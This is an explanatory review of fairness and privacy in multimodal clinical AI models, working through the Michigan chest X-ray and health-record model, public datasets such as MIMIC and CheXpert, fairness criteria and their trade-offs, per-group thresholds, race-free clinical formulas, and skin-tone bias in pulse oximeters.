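# Bias, fairness and patient privacy in multimodal biomedical AI

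## Multimodal clinical models and the groups they serve

A multimodal clinical model is a computer program that combines several kinds of patient data, such as a scan, blood results and a doctor's note, to estimate what illness a patient has or how the patient will fare. Developers fit the program to the records of past patients instead of writing its rules by hand. As a result, it may make more mistakes for some groups than for others, for instance by race, sex or income, and it may reveal information about the people whose records the developers used. These concerns are connected because comparing groups requires holding the sensitive details that define them.

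### One patient, two kinds of data

*Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) describes a small multimodal model built at the University of Michigan. It concerns acute respiratory failure, in which a patient needs a ventilator or similar support to breathe. Doctors treat three common causes with different drugs, using antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They often have to choose a treatment before the cause is clear.

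A hypothetical 63-year-old woman, Black according to her hospital record, arrives short of breath and goes on a ventilator the same evening. Staff take a chest X-ray and, over the first 24 hours, measure her blood pressure and oxygen and send blood to the laboratory. Each kind of data is a modality, which *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) defines as a distinct source or type of medical information about a patient. The Michigan model uses two modalities, the X-ray and the structured part of the record, which includes her age, gender and race as well as the measurements. Other models add free-text notes, electrocardiograms or genetic data.

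Software turns the patient's record into 326 yes-or-no entries, each stored as a 1 or 0. A temperature of 37°C, for example, becomes five digits, one for each temperature range, with a 1 in the range that fits and 0 in the others. If nobody took her temperature, all five digits are 0. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately kept these gaps because a missing test is informative. A doctor who orders procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, probably suspects pneumonia already, and in the Michigan data the presence of that test correlated with the diagnosis (0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1). The model's inputs therefore contain information about what her doctors thought and did, as well as the state of her body.

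The X-ray is instead converted by an encoder, here a neural network named DenseNet-121, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The information is spread across the list, and individual numbers need not correspond to anything a radiologist would name. The Michigan team had too few patients to train a network of this size from scratch, so they trained it on public X-rays from Stanford and Boston and then kept its settings fixed. How the encoder converts this woman's X-ray therefore depends on X-rays from patients in two other states.

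Fusion combines the two lists. In this model, the software simply places them end to end, and a final layer weighs all the numbers and returns a probability for each disease. The three probabilities need not add up to 100%, since a patient can have more than one of the diseases, as 10% of the Michigan patients did. The same method can be used with more modalities. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) joined embeddings of vital signs, X-rays and radiology reports, each between several hundred and about 1,400 numbers long, and passed them to an ordinary logistic regression.

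Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, call this kind of joining late fusion and compare it with designs that let the modalities influence each other earlier. The difference matters clinically because a shadow on the lung suggests bacterial pneumonia in a patient with fever and a high white cell count, but may be an old change in a patient with neither.

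If the model gives the woman a 45% probability of pneumonia, whether it flags her depends on the decision threshold someone has chosen, the score at or above which the output counts as positive. The model flags her at a threshold of 40% but not at 50%, though her lungs are the same in both cases. Jabbour and colleagues meant the output as an aid for a doctor who would also examine the patient and take her history. One reason for caution was that, for heart failure, the image part of the model relied partly on visible pacemakers. A pacemaker is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease, so the model could underestimate the risk for a patient who has heart failure but no pacemaker.

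### Counting the errors

In the Michigan test data, about 32 of every 100 patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the flagged patients would have the disease. At that threshold, the combined model flagged 81% of the patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and 40% of those without it (its false positive rate). Of every 100 such patients, it would flag 26 of the 32 with pneumonia, miss the other six, and flag 27 of the 68 without it.

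The version with the X-ray alone had a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 31%, or 21 ill patients found and 21 false alarms per hundred patients. Adding the record found five more ill patients per hundred but also raised six more false alarms. It is impossible to tell from these counts whether the model is better or only has a looser threshold.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) shows whether the record added useful information, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. If three patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2, the patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. In Michigan, the combined model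 reached 0.79 for pneumonia, against 0.74 for either modality alone, so the record did add useful information.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk in the example would leave it at 0.83. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match the observed ones. If a model gives 50 patients a 20% risk, about 10 of them should have the disease. If 20 do, the model understates the risk, and a doctor who trusts it will undertreat. Jabbour and colleagues sorted their predictions into five bands, averaged the gap between predicted and observed risk (the expected calibration error), and judged the result fair.

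No threshold is inherently correct, so researchers have to choose one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, chose the threshold that maximizes sensitivity minus the false positive rate. This rule differs from the Michigan one and would flag different people. Their work also shows how the term "false positive" can mislead. Missed patients are false negatives for most labels, but chest X-ray datasets often include a "no finding" label, for which a false positive is an ill person whom the model calls healthy.

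All these measures assume that each patient's true diagnosis is known. In Michigan, 17 physicians reviewed the charts and scored each diagnosis from 1 (very likely) to 4 (unlikely), and patients with an average score below 2.5 were labeled as having the disease. Reviewers of the same patient agreed about pneumonia 78% of the time, and 23% of patients had only one reviewer. For a second test in Boston, the team had no clinical notes, so they inferred the diagnosis from billing codes and the drugs given. A sensitivity of 81% therefore means that the model identified 81% of the patients labeled with the disease by one of these methods.

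### What recorded race, sex and insurance mean

Jabbour and colleagues reported these results for whole cohorts, without a breakdown by race or sex. A breakdown by race would probably have been hard because the test sets included few Black patients. Each test set held about 324 patients. One in ten Michigan patients was Black, so about 32 patients in that test set would be Black, and about ten of them would have pneumonia if it were equally common in all groups. Missing one more of them would lower the sensitivity for Black patients by about ten percentage points. Only two or three Black patients would have COPD.

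The racial and ethnic categories also have problems. Race is a social category, and hospital records usually take it from the patient's own answer or a staff member's guess. Patients in the Boston X-ray collection reported their own race, according to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study of 1,054 chest X-rays, the investigators assigned ethnicity by observation. Their groups were Chinese, Malay, Indian, and White or multiracial, which do not match the American ones. The entry is also often uninformative, with race "other or unknown" for 6% of the Michigan patients and 41% of those in Boston.

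Breaking down a model's performance by recorded race can show whether it works worse for people whom a hospital classes as Black, which is the right comparison if the concern is unequal treatment. It cannot show why, because recorded race reflects ancestry, income, which hospital a person can reach and how staff respond to them.

Datasets also differ in how they record sex. Clinicians assigned it in Stanford's X-ray collection, while patients reported it in the collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some datasets label the column "gender", and *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* treats the entry as sex on the grounds that X-rays reveal anatomy. A difference between patients recorded as men and women may come from anatomy, such as breast tissue in front of the lungs, or from differences in when doctors order a scan. A field with two values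 also does not identify transgender and intersex patients, so an audit that relies on it can find nothing about them.

Hospital data mostly contain only proxies for socioeconomic position. In the United States, the usual proxy is insurance type. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, so comparing Medicaid patients with privately insured patients roughly compares poorer and richer patients. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so a gap for Medicare patients may reflect age. The other proxy is the typical income of the patient's neighbourhood. It reflects local conditions, such as the distance to a clinic, but gives the same figure to neighbours with very different incomes. It also requires an address, which data holders normally remove before sharing records.

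### The datasets behind the evidence

Much of the research on these questions uses a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Place of origin | Kinds of data | Patient attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR) | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Hospital records, notes, chest X-rays | Age, sex, race, insurance |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | Chest X-rays | Age, sex, race |
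| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, Maryland | Chest X-rays | Age, sex |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | Massachusetts Eye and Ear, Boston | Eye images and clinical notes, for glaucoma | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, preferred language, marital status |
| INSPECT | Stanford, California | CT scans, radiology reports and records, for blood clots in the lung | Age, sex, race |

MIMIC matters most for multimodal work because researchers can link its parts. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its health records, which contain measurements, orders, diagnoses, treatments and notes. *M3*, a paper on software for querying these records, reports that they have since grown to cover about 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays. The linked part is far smaller. Yin and colleagues started with 73,181 intensive-care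 stays from an earlier release, kept 26,947 after excluding short and unsuitable ones, and found a chest X-ray from around the time of admission for only 7,149. Part of the shortfall may be because their records run from 2008 to 2019, while the X-rays run only from 2011 to 2016.

None of these collections is a sample of the general public. MIMIC's X-rays lean toward emergency and intensive-care patients, as *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* points out. MIMIC records race and insurance only for patients who reached intensive care, so around 100,000 X-rays lack this information. The NIH hospital treats people free of charge but selects patients whose illnesses its institutes are studying. These differences in who is treated have a large effect on the data. According to *Apples-to-Apples*, people aged 80 or over account for 1% of NIH images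 and 16% of CheXpert images, and fluid around the lungs appears in 12% of NIH images and 40% of CheXpert images. A model may do worse at one of these hospitals because the patients there are older and sicker.

Four of the five datasets in the table include race, which is unusual. Yang and colleagues used five chest X-ray datasets from three countries, and only MIMIC and CheXpert recorded race. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* reports that 54 of the 179 human studies in that public archive gave race and 77 gave sex. Researchers who want to study race need datasets that record it, so the evidence comes largely from academic hospitals in Boston and at Stanford. Even in these datasets, Black patients account for only 16% of the MIMIC images and 5% of the CheXpert images, by Yang and colleagues' count.

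### Two privacy questions

When hospitals share records in public datasets, someone may be able to work out who a patient is from the data. To guard against this, MIMIC's custodians remove identifying details and give access only to credentialed researchers. A patient can still be recognisable after names are removed, particularly when several modalities describe the same hospital stay.

The other question is whether a model can reveal whose records it was trained on. The Michigan case shows that this question can arise even when a hospital keeps its data private. The university does not publish the patient records, but Jabbour and colleagues released the trained weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Each version was trained on about 970 patients. For pneumonia, the combined model reached an AUROC of 0.89 on its training patients and 0.79 on new ones, a gap the team attributed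 to some overfitting to the clinical data. Membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data, can exploit this kind of gap, though the gap does not prove that an outsider could pick out a Michigan patient.

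## What it means for a model to work worse for one group

Whether a model works worse for one group depends on the measure used, and common measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. For example, a hypothetical model flags patients for a disease in two groups of 1,000 people. The disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B. In both groups, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

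| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 67% | 47% |

The model flags ill patients at the same rate in both groups, and the same is true of healthy patients. The positive predictive value (PPV), in the last row, differs greatly between the groups. If a doctor treats everyone the model flags, two thirds of the treated patients in group A need the treatment, but fewer than half of those in group B do. The flags are less reliable for group B only because the disease is rarer there.

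### Six criteria

Each criterion below captures a different worry about such a model.

| Criterion | Condition | Harm it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (equal selection rates) | P(flag) is the same in A and B | One group gets less of what a flag brings, such as a scan |
| Equal opportunity (equal sensitivity) | P(flag, given ill) is the same in A and B | Missed disease |
| Equalised odds | P(flag, given ill) and P(flag, given healthy) are both the same in A and B | Missed disease and needless tests |
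| Calibration within groups | In each group, P(ill, given score s) = s for every score s | A risk figure that is right for one group and wrong for another |
| Predictive parity (equal predictive value) | P(ill, given flag) is the same in A and B | Flags that doctors can trust less for one group |
| Best worst-group performance | Choose the model with the highest min(M_A, M_B), where M is a measure such as sensitivity | Poor service for some group, whatever the others get |

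The model in the example satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds but not predictive parity. It also fails demographic parity, because it flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B. It is hard to fault the model for this difference. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when the outcome is more common in one group. In this example, a perfect predictor would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. A hospital could also satisfy demographic parity by flagging the right people in group A and random people in group B, as long as the percentages matched. One advantage of demographic parity is that it does not use the recorded diagnoses, so errors in them cannot distort it.

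Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity instead. They had in mind decisions such as lending, where people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. In a clinic, the equivalent of the borrower who would repay is the ill patient who would benefit from treatment.

A calibrated model can fail predictive parity, even though the two criteria look similar. Suppose a model with a threshold of 50% correctly assigns a risk of 90% to every flagged patient in group A and 60% to every flagged patient in group B. Its PPV is then 90% in group A and 60% in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, attributes such differences to how scores are distributed in each group.

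Worst-group performance doesn't measure the size of the gap between groups. Suppose model X has a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 80% in the other, while model Y has 78% in both. Model Y has no gap but misses more patients in each group, and model X ranks higher on worst-group performance because its lower sensitivity, 80%, is still above 78%.

Which criterion matters most depends on how doctors will use the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches equal false negative rates to screening tests that trigger a second look, and calibration to scores that a physician compares with a single threshold. By that reasoning, calibration matters most for the Michigan pneumonia model, because doctors would read its probabilities directly, while equal false negative rates matter most for a model that sorts X-rays into urgent and routine.

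### Underdiagnosis and the "no finding" label

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom a model classifies as healthy. For a model that detects a disease, this is the false negative rate, or one minus the sensitivity, so it is 20% for both groups in the example.

For the "no finding" label on chest X-rays, the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate, meaning the share of patients with an abnormality for whom the model outputs "no finding". If 100 patients have an abnormality and the model outputs "no finding" for 15 of them, the rate is 15%.

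A model with a high false positive rate for pneumonia leads to needless tests, but one with a high false positive rate for "no finding" misses illness. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models missed illness in this way more often in patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026).

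### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute about these criteria concerned COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Critics replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, and that some conflict of this kind was unavoidable because the groups reoffended at different rates (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data).

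Her result comes from counting. In a group where a share p has the condition, the ill and flagged make up p × sensitivity of the group. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the healthy share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

In group A this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, and in group B it is 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. Now add three premises:

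1. The PPV is the same in both groups.
2. The sensitivity is the same in both groups.
3. The prevalence p differs.

The second and third factors of the equation are then the same across the groups, but the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. Retraining cannot change this, because the equation holds for any way of making yes-or-no decisions, including a doctor's.

To increase group B's PPV to 67% while still finding 80 ill patients, the model could give only 40 false alarms in that group, a false positive rate of 4.4%. Healthy people in group A, where the rate is 10%, would then get false alarms more than twice as often as those in group B. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a model can satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity if one accepts unequal false positive rates.

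Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Their premises are:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. Ill people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the prediction is perfect. If a score is calibrated, a fifth of the people who score 20% are ill, and likewise for every other score, so the scores in a group add up to the number of ill people. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y that of ill people, each the same in both groups. Then 800x + 200y = 200 in group A and 900x + 100y = 100 in group B. These simplify to 4x + y = 1 and 9x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1, which means every healthy person scores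 0 and every ill person scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three can nearly hold only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Besides the two exceptions in that theorem, Chouldechova's equation also allows a model that never raises a false alarm, even if it misses patients, because its PPV is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. The unavoidable gap in false positive rates can also be small. If a model has a PPV of 67% and a sensitivity of 80% in two groups with prevalences of 20% and 19%, its false positive rates would be 10% and 9.4%.

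Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a larger exception by requiring the score to be calibrated but only the decision to have equal error rates. Both requirements can be met if, in each group, the PPV is at least as high as the threshold and the share of ill people among the unflagged is below it. The example meets these conditions at a threshold of 20%. Flagged patients can be assigned a risk of 67% in group A and 47% in group B, and unflagged patients 5% and 2%, respectively. These risks are calibrated because they are the observed frequencies (rounded), and the 20% threshold reproduces the original flags, with equal error rates. Kleinberg's theorem still holds because the average risk assigned to ill patients differs between the groups, at about 54% in group A and 38% in group B. This simple score is crude, with only two values per group. Reich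 and Vijaykumar give a method for finding the most accurate score that is calibrated and produces decisions with equal error rates, and show that more informative data make such a score easier to find.

### Ranking gaps and threshold gaps

Error rates can differ between groups because the model ranks one group's patients less well, which lowers that group's AUROC. They can also differ when the model ranks patients equally well in both groups but gives one group lower scores overall. In the following example, group B's scores are group A's scores minus 0.2.

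| | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | False positive rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.3, 0.2 | 8/9 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Group B | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35, 0.1, 0.0 | 8/9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The model misses two of the three ill patients in group B, but an auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that it serves that group better. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 makes its error rates the same as group A's without retraining. If the model had a lower AUROC for group B, moving the threshold would only exchange missed patients for false alarms.

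Lotfinia and colleagues tested which of these gaps occurs in medical imaging. They ran 702,206 chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images from ten public datasets through 13 public encoders. They then trained simple classifiers (logistic regressions) on the embeddings, leaving the encoders unchanged. This produced 133 models: 117 for chest X-rays, one for each pairing of nine encoders with 13 findings, plus eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma. For each model, the team set a single threshold for all patients that caught 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

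The team measured each gap as the highest group value minus the lowest. Chance alone makes such a gap larger than zero, so they resampled patients 1,000 times to estimate how large it would be if the groups did not differ, and corrected for the number of models. These are the race gaps for the 117 chest X-ray models within each hospital that recorded race:

| | Boston (MIMIC) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
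|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median false positive rate gap (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

For every 100 images without the finding in question, the typical Boston model gave 12 more false alarms in the race group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At Stanford the difference was six.

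When the team pooled the data from all hospitals, the AUROC gap became significant in 40 of the 117 models. But all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from Stanford, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison between hospitals.

Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, as in the shifted scores above. In Boston, the same race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Hispanic patients most often had the lowest rate on each measure. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13 of 100 healthy images from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from White patients. They found the disease in 50 of 100 images from Hispanic patients who had it, compared with 70 of 100 for White patients. The pattern was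 weaker at Stanford (48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance), where Black patients most often had the lowest rates.

Changing the encoder made little difference to the race gap. The team built 299 more chest X-ray models from 22 encoders that they trained themselves and one with random settings. The median race gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 0.089 for encoders trained on the ordinary data, 0.096 for those trained on racially balanced data and 0.093 for the random one. Because the random encoder had learned from no patient data and still gave about the same gap, the encoder's training data are an unlikely cause.

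The pattern for race did not hold for every attribute. Sex gaps in AUROC were significant in only one of five datasets, PadChest, mostly for an enlarged heart. Age gaps in AUROC were significant in 64 of the 117 models within hospitals, so these models differed by age in how well they ranked patients with a condition above those without it. Insurance gaps in AUROC were significant in 59 models, but in none when the team compared patients of similar age.

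The design cannot show that the models rank patients of all races equally well, because it could easily miss a moderate gap. In Boston, an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to reach significance, even before the correction for testing many models. When the team added noise to the smallest group's scores to create a gap, the test detected it only 25% of the time at a median gap of 0.042 and 64% of the time at 0.078. The evidence that the models miss more findings in some groups is weaker than the evidence on false alarms, because it rests on the order of the groups and no race gap in sensitivity was significant. The 117 models share the same patients, so the 107 significant results are far from independent.

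The study also can't identify the cause of the false positive gap. If a disease is more common in one group, even a well-calibrated model will tend to give that group higher scores and more false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues did not compare calibration. Errors in the diagnoses could affect every measure. The race results come from two American hospitals and from classifiers that use only images.

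Evidence on race gaps in multimodal models is thinner. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined a model that predicts death in intensive care from vital signs, notes and demographic data. Its AUROC was only slightly higher for White patients (0.89) than for Black patients (0.86). The gap was larger for the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV at different levels of sensitivity: 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. This measure tends to fall when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of Black patients died, against 13% of patients overall. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from the lower death rate, as with the PPV gap in the first example. But a resampling test found that the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, so it may also be worse at ranking Black patients by risk.

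### A separate threshold for each group

If a gap comes from the threshold, the easiest remedy is to give each group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues showed that this requires only the score and the patient's group, and that one threshold per group is enough to equalise sensitivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which a model with a common threshold of 0.50 misses 28% of positive cases in group A and 53% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 reduces its misses to 27% but raises its false positive rate from 9% to 27%, level with group A's. Group B's PPV falls from 69% to about 54%, by Chouldechova's equation.

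Whether these thresholds are fair depends on whether the scores are calibrated. A patient with a score of 0.40 gets a flag in group B but not in group A. If the scores are calibrated, two patients with the same risk receive different care because of their group. If the scores understate the risk in group B, the lower threshold corrects an error. An auditor can check calibration from scores and diagnoses, but these don't show why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. In one, the score adds points for group membership. In the other, it uses a real predictor, such as income for loan repayment, that differs between groups. Most people would judge these cases differently, but no test based only on scores, outcomes and groups can tell them apart.

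Equalising both error rates can also harm one group without helping the other. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, the model can find 90% of ill patients in group A but only 80% in group B. To equalise both rates at that false positive rate, the hospital must let sensitivity in group A drop to 80%. If group A has 200 ill patients, the model then misses 20 more of them, and nobody in group B benefits. Hardt and colleagues found that equalising both rates may also require random decisions for patients with intermediate scores. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports a similar result for scores that must stay calibrated, where equalising even one error rate means replacing some patients' predictions, chosen at random, with the group average. Equalising only sensitivity avoids the harm to group A, because the hospital can lower group B's threshold and accept more false alarms.

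A hospital that uses race-specific thresholds needs to know each patient's race when the model runs. Many records lack a usable entry, and someone with two backgrounds has no obvious threshold. Since May 2025, the US federal rule *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* has required health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, and to mitigate discrimination from those tools, according to Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*. A race-specific threshold would probably count as such an input, but the rule does not ban these tools outright.

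### The removal of race from clinical formulas

Race-specific thresholds would also go against a trend in medicine. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF, describes how a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean.

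Until 2021, the formula for estimating kidney function raised the estimates for Black patients by around 16% to 21%, which could hide severe disease and delay a transplant, according to Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*. The US transplant network later required programmes to submit corrections for Black patients on the waiting list. Health systems have adopted the new formula unevenly, according to McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*.

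This precedent is only partly relevant, because the kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier than they were, whereas a threshold that equalises sensitivity would flag more patients in a group whose disease the model misses. But medicine has also dropped adjustments that worked in the other direction. An older heart-risk calculator gave Black patients a higher estimated risk, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins, according to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*. Its race-free replacement, PREVENT, became the standard in March 2026, as a doctor writes in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026).

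A medical standard that leaves out race still depends on a judgement about what a difference between groups means. Doctors compare a patient's lung function with that of healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and formerly also of the same race. Black Americans have lower average readings, so the race-specific standard worked much like a lower threshold for abnormality. It could hide lung disease in Black patients, but it also protected Black applicants from rejection for jobs that require healthy lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the new common standard lies 62% of the way from the old Black standard to the White one. This is equivalent to assuming that harmful exposures such as pollution cause 62% of the difference and that the rest is normal. The medical societies that chose this standard did not use the criteria above, and none of the seven society reports that Adibi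 and Sadatsafavi examined cited research on algorithmic fairness.

Two societies kept race in their formulas for thoracic surgery and fracture risk because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much for underserved patients. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (2023) concluded that including race can be beneficial, neutral or harmful depending on the algorithm. The benefit may often be modest, because a more accurate risk estimate changes a patient's care only if it moves the patient across the decision threshold. Gotkine (2024) reports in *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* that Coots and colleagues compared predictions with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and found a smaller clinical benefit than expected.

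Hospitals can also adjust thresholds without using race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view (from the front or from the back). This probably won't remove the whole gap, because when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital and view, the race gap in false positive rate was still significant in 102 of the 117 models.

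## How unequal care enters the training data

Lotfinia and colleagues measured a racial gap in false alarms but could not identify its cause. One possible cause is the training data, because hospital records are a by-product of care and patients do not all receive the same care. Unequal care can affect a model in four ways.

| Route | What differs between groups | How it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
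| Selection | Who reaches a hospital that shares its data, and at what stage of illness | The model has few or unusual examples from some groups |
| Measurement | How accurately a device reads the body | The same illness produces different numbers |
| Labels | How well the recorded diagnosis or outcome reflects illness | The model learns to repeat errors in the record |
| Notes | How clinicians describe similar patients | The wording becomes an input, or software turns it into a label |

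The routes need different remedies. Adding patients from a neglected group helps with selection bias, but collecting more readings from a faulty device repeats the same error.

### Who is in the data

Some groups are almost absent from medical datasets. Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, note that only 1.4% of patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, are Asian. That is too few to reliably estimate how common particular mutations are in this group. They also cite an audit that put the Global South's share of the major medical datasets below 0.7%.

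Underrepresentation raises a group's error rate because training reduces the total number of errors, regardless of which group they affect. Suppose a model uses a single cut-off on some measurement for everyone, and lowering it would correct errors for 20 of every 100 women but cause new errors for 10 of every 100 men. With 500 women and 500 men in the training data, the lower cut-off corrects 100 errors and causes 50, so training selects it. With 100 women and 900 men, it corrects 20 and causes 90, so training keeps the higher one. A flexible model that can tell women from men could use a separate cut-off for each, but it would have data from only 100 women to learn theirs.

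Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used chest X-rays to test the effect in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to recognise 14 diseases in the NIH collection and varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. They kept the amount of data constant and used the same number of images of each disease for men and women, so that only the patients' sex changed. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

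Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when the minority sex made up a quarter of the images, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with balanced data. But a model trained on balanced data did about as well for each sex as a model trained on that sex alone, although it was trained on half as many images of that sex. The pattern also appeared in the Stanford data and with two other types of network.

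Balancing the number of patients does not remove every gap, however. For race, balancing the encoder's training data did not narrow the gap that Lotfinia and colleagues measured. In brain scans, the gap between the sexes can favour women, as the title of *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* indicates. Groups can also differ in how many of their members are ill, a difference that Larrazabal and colleagues deliberately removed. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment with two training sets, one in which the disease was equally common in both sexes and one in which all the ill patients were men. A model trained on the second set can use male anatomy as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The test pool contained only 40 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

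Unequal care can also affect the stage of disease at which patients enter the data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of two places with different rules for ultrasound referral. Patients in one place get their scans later, when the disease looks different. A dataset could include equal numbers of patients from both places and still contain no early disease from one of them.

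### How devices measure the body

A pulse oximeter estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's blood carries oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and compares how much of each the tissue absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also affects the light, and most devices read too high on darker skin when oxygen is low. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) link the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths and argue that single-wavelength sources could minimise it. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a laser prototype showed almost no difference by pigmentation, but US regulators have not approved it for clinical use.

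The best recent evidence comes from England, where the health service gave fingertip oximeters to people with COVID-19 to use at home. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on 903 intensive-care patients. They compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples taken at the same time, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity.

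Readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin. This small shift had a large effect near the decision threshold. Patients in the home scheme were told to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true value was 92% or less, depending on the oximeter model, the reading was still above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. False alarms were less common for darker skin, as with the shifted scores described earlier.

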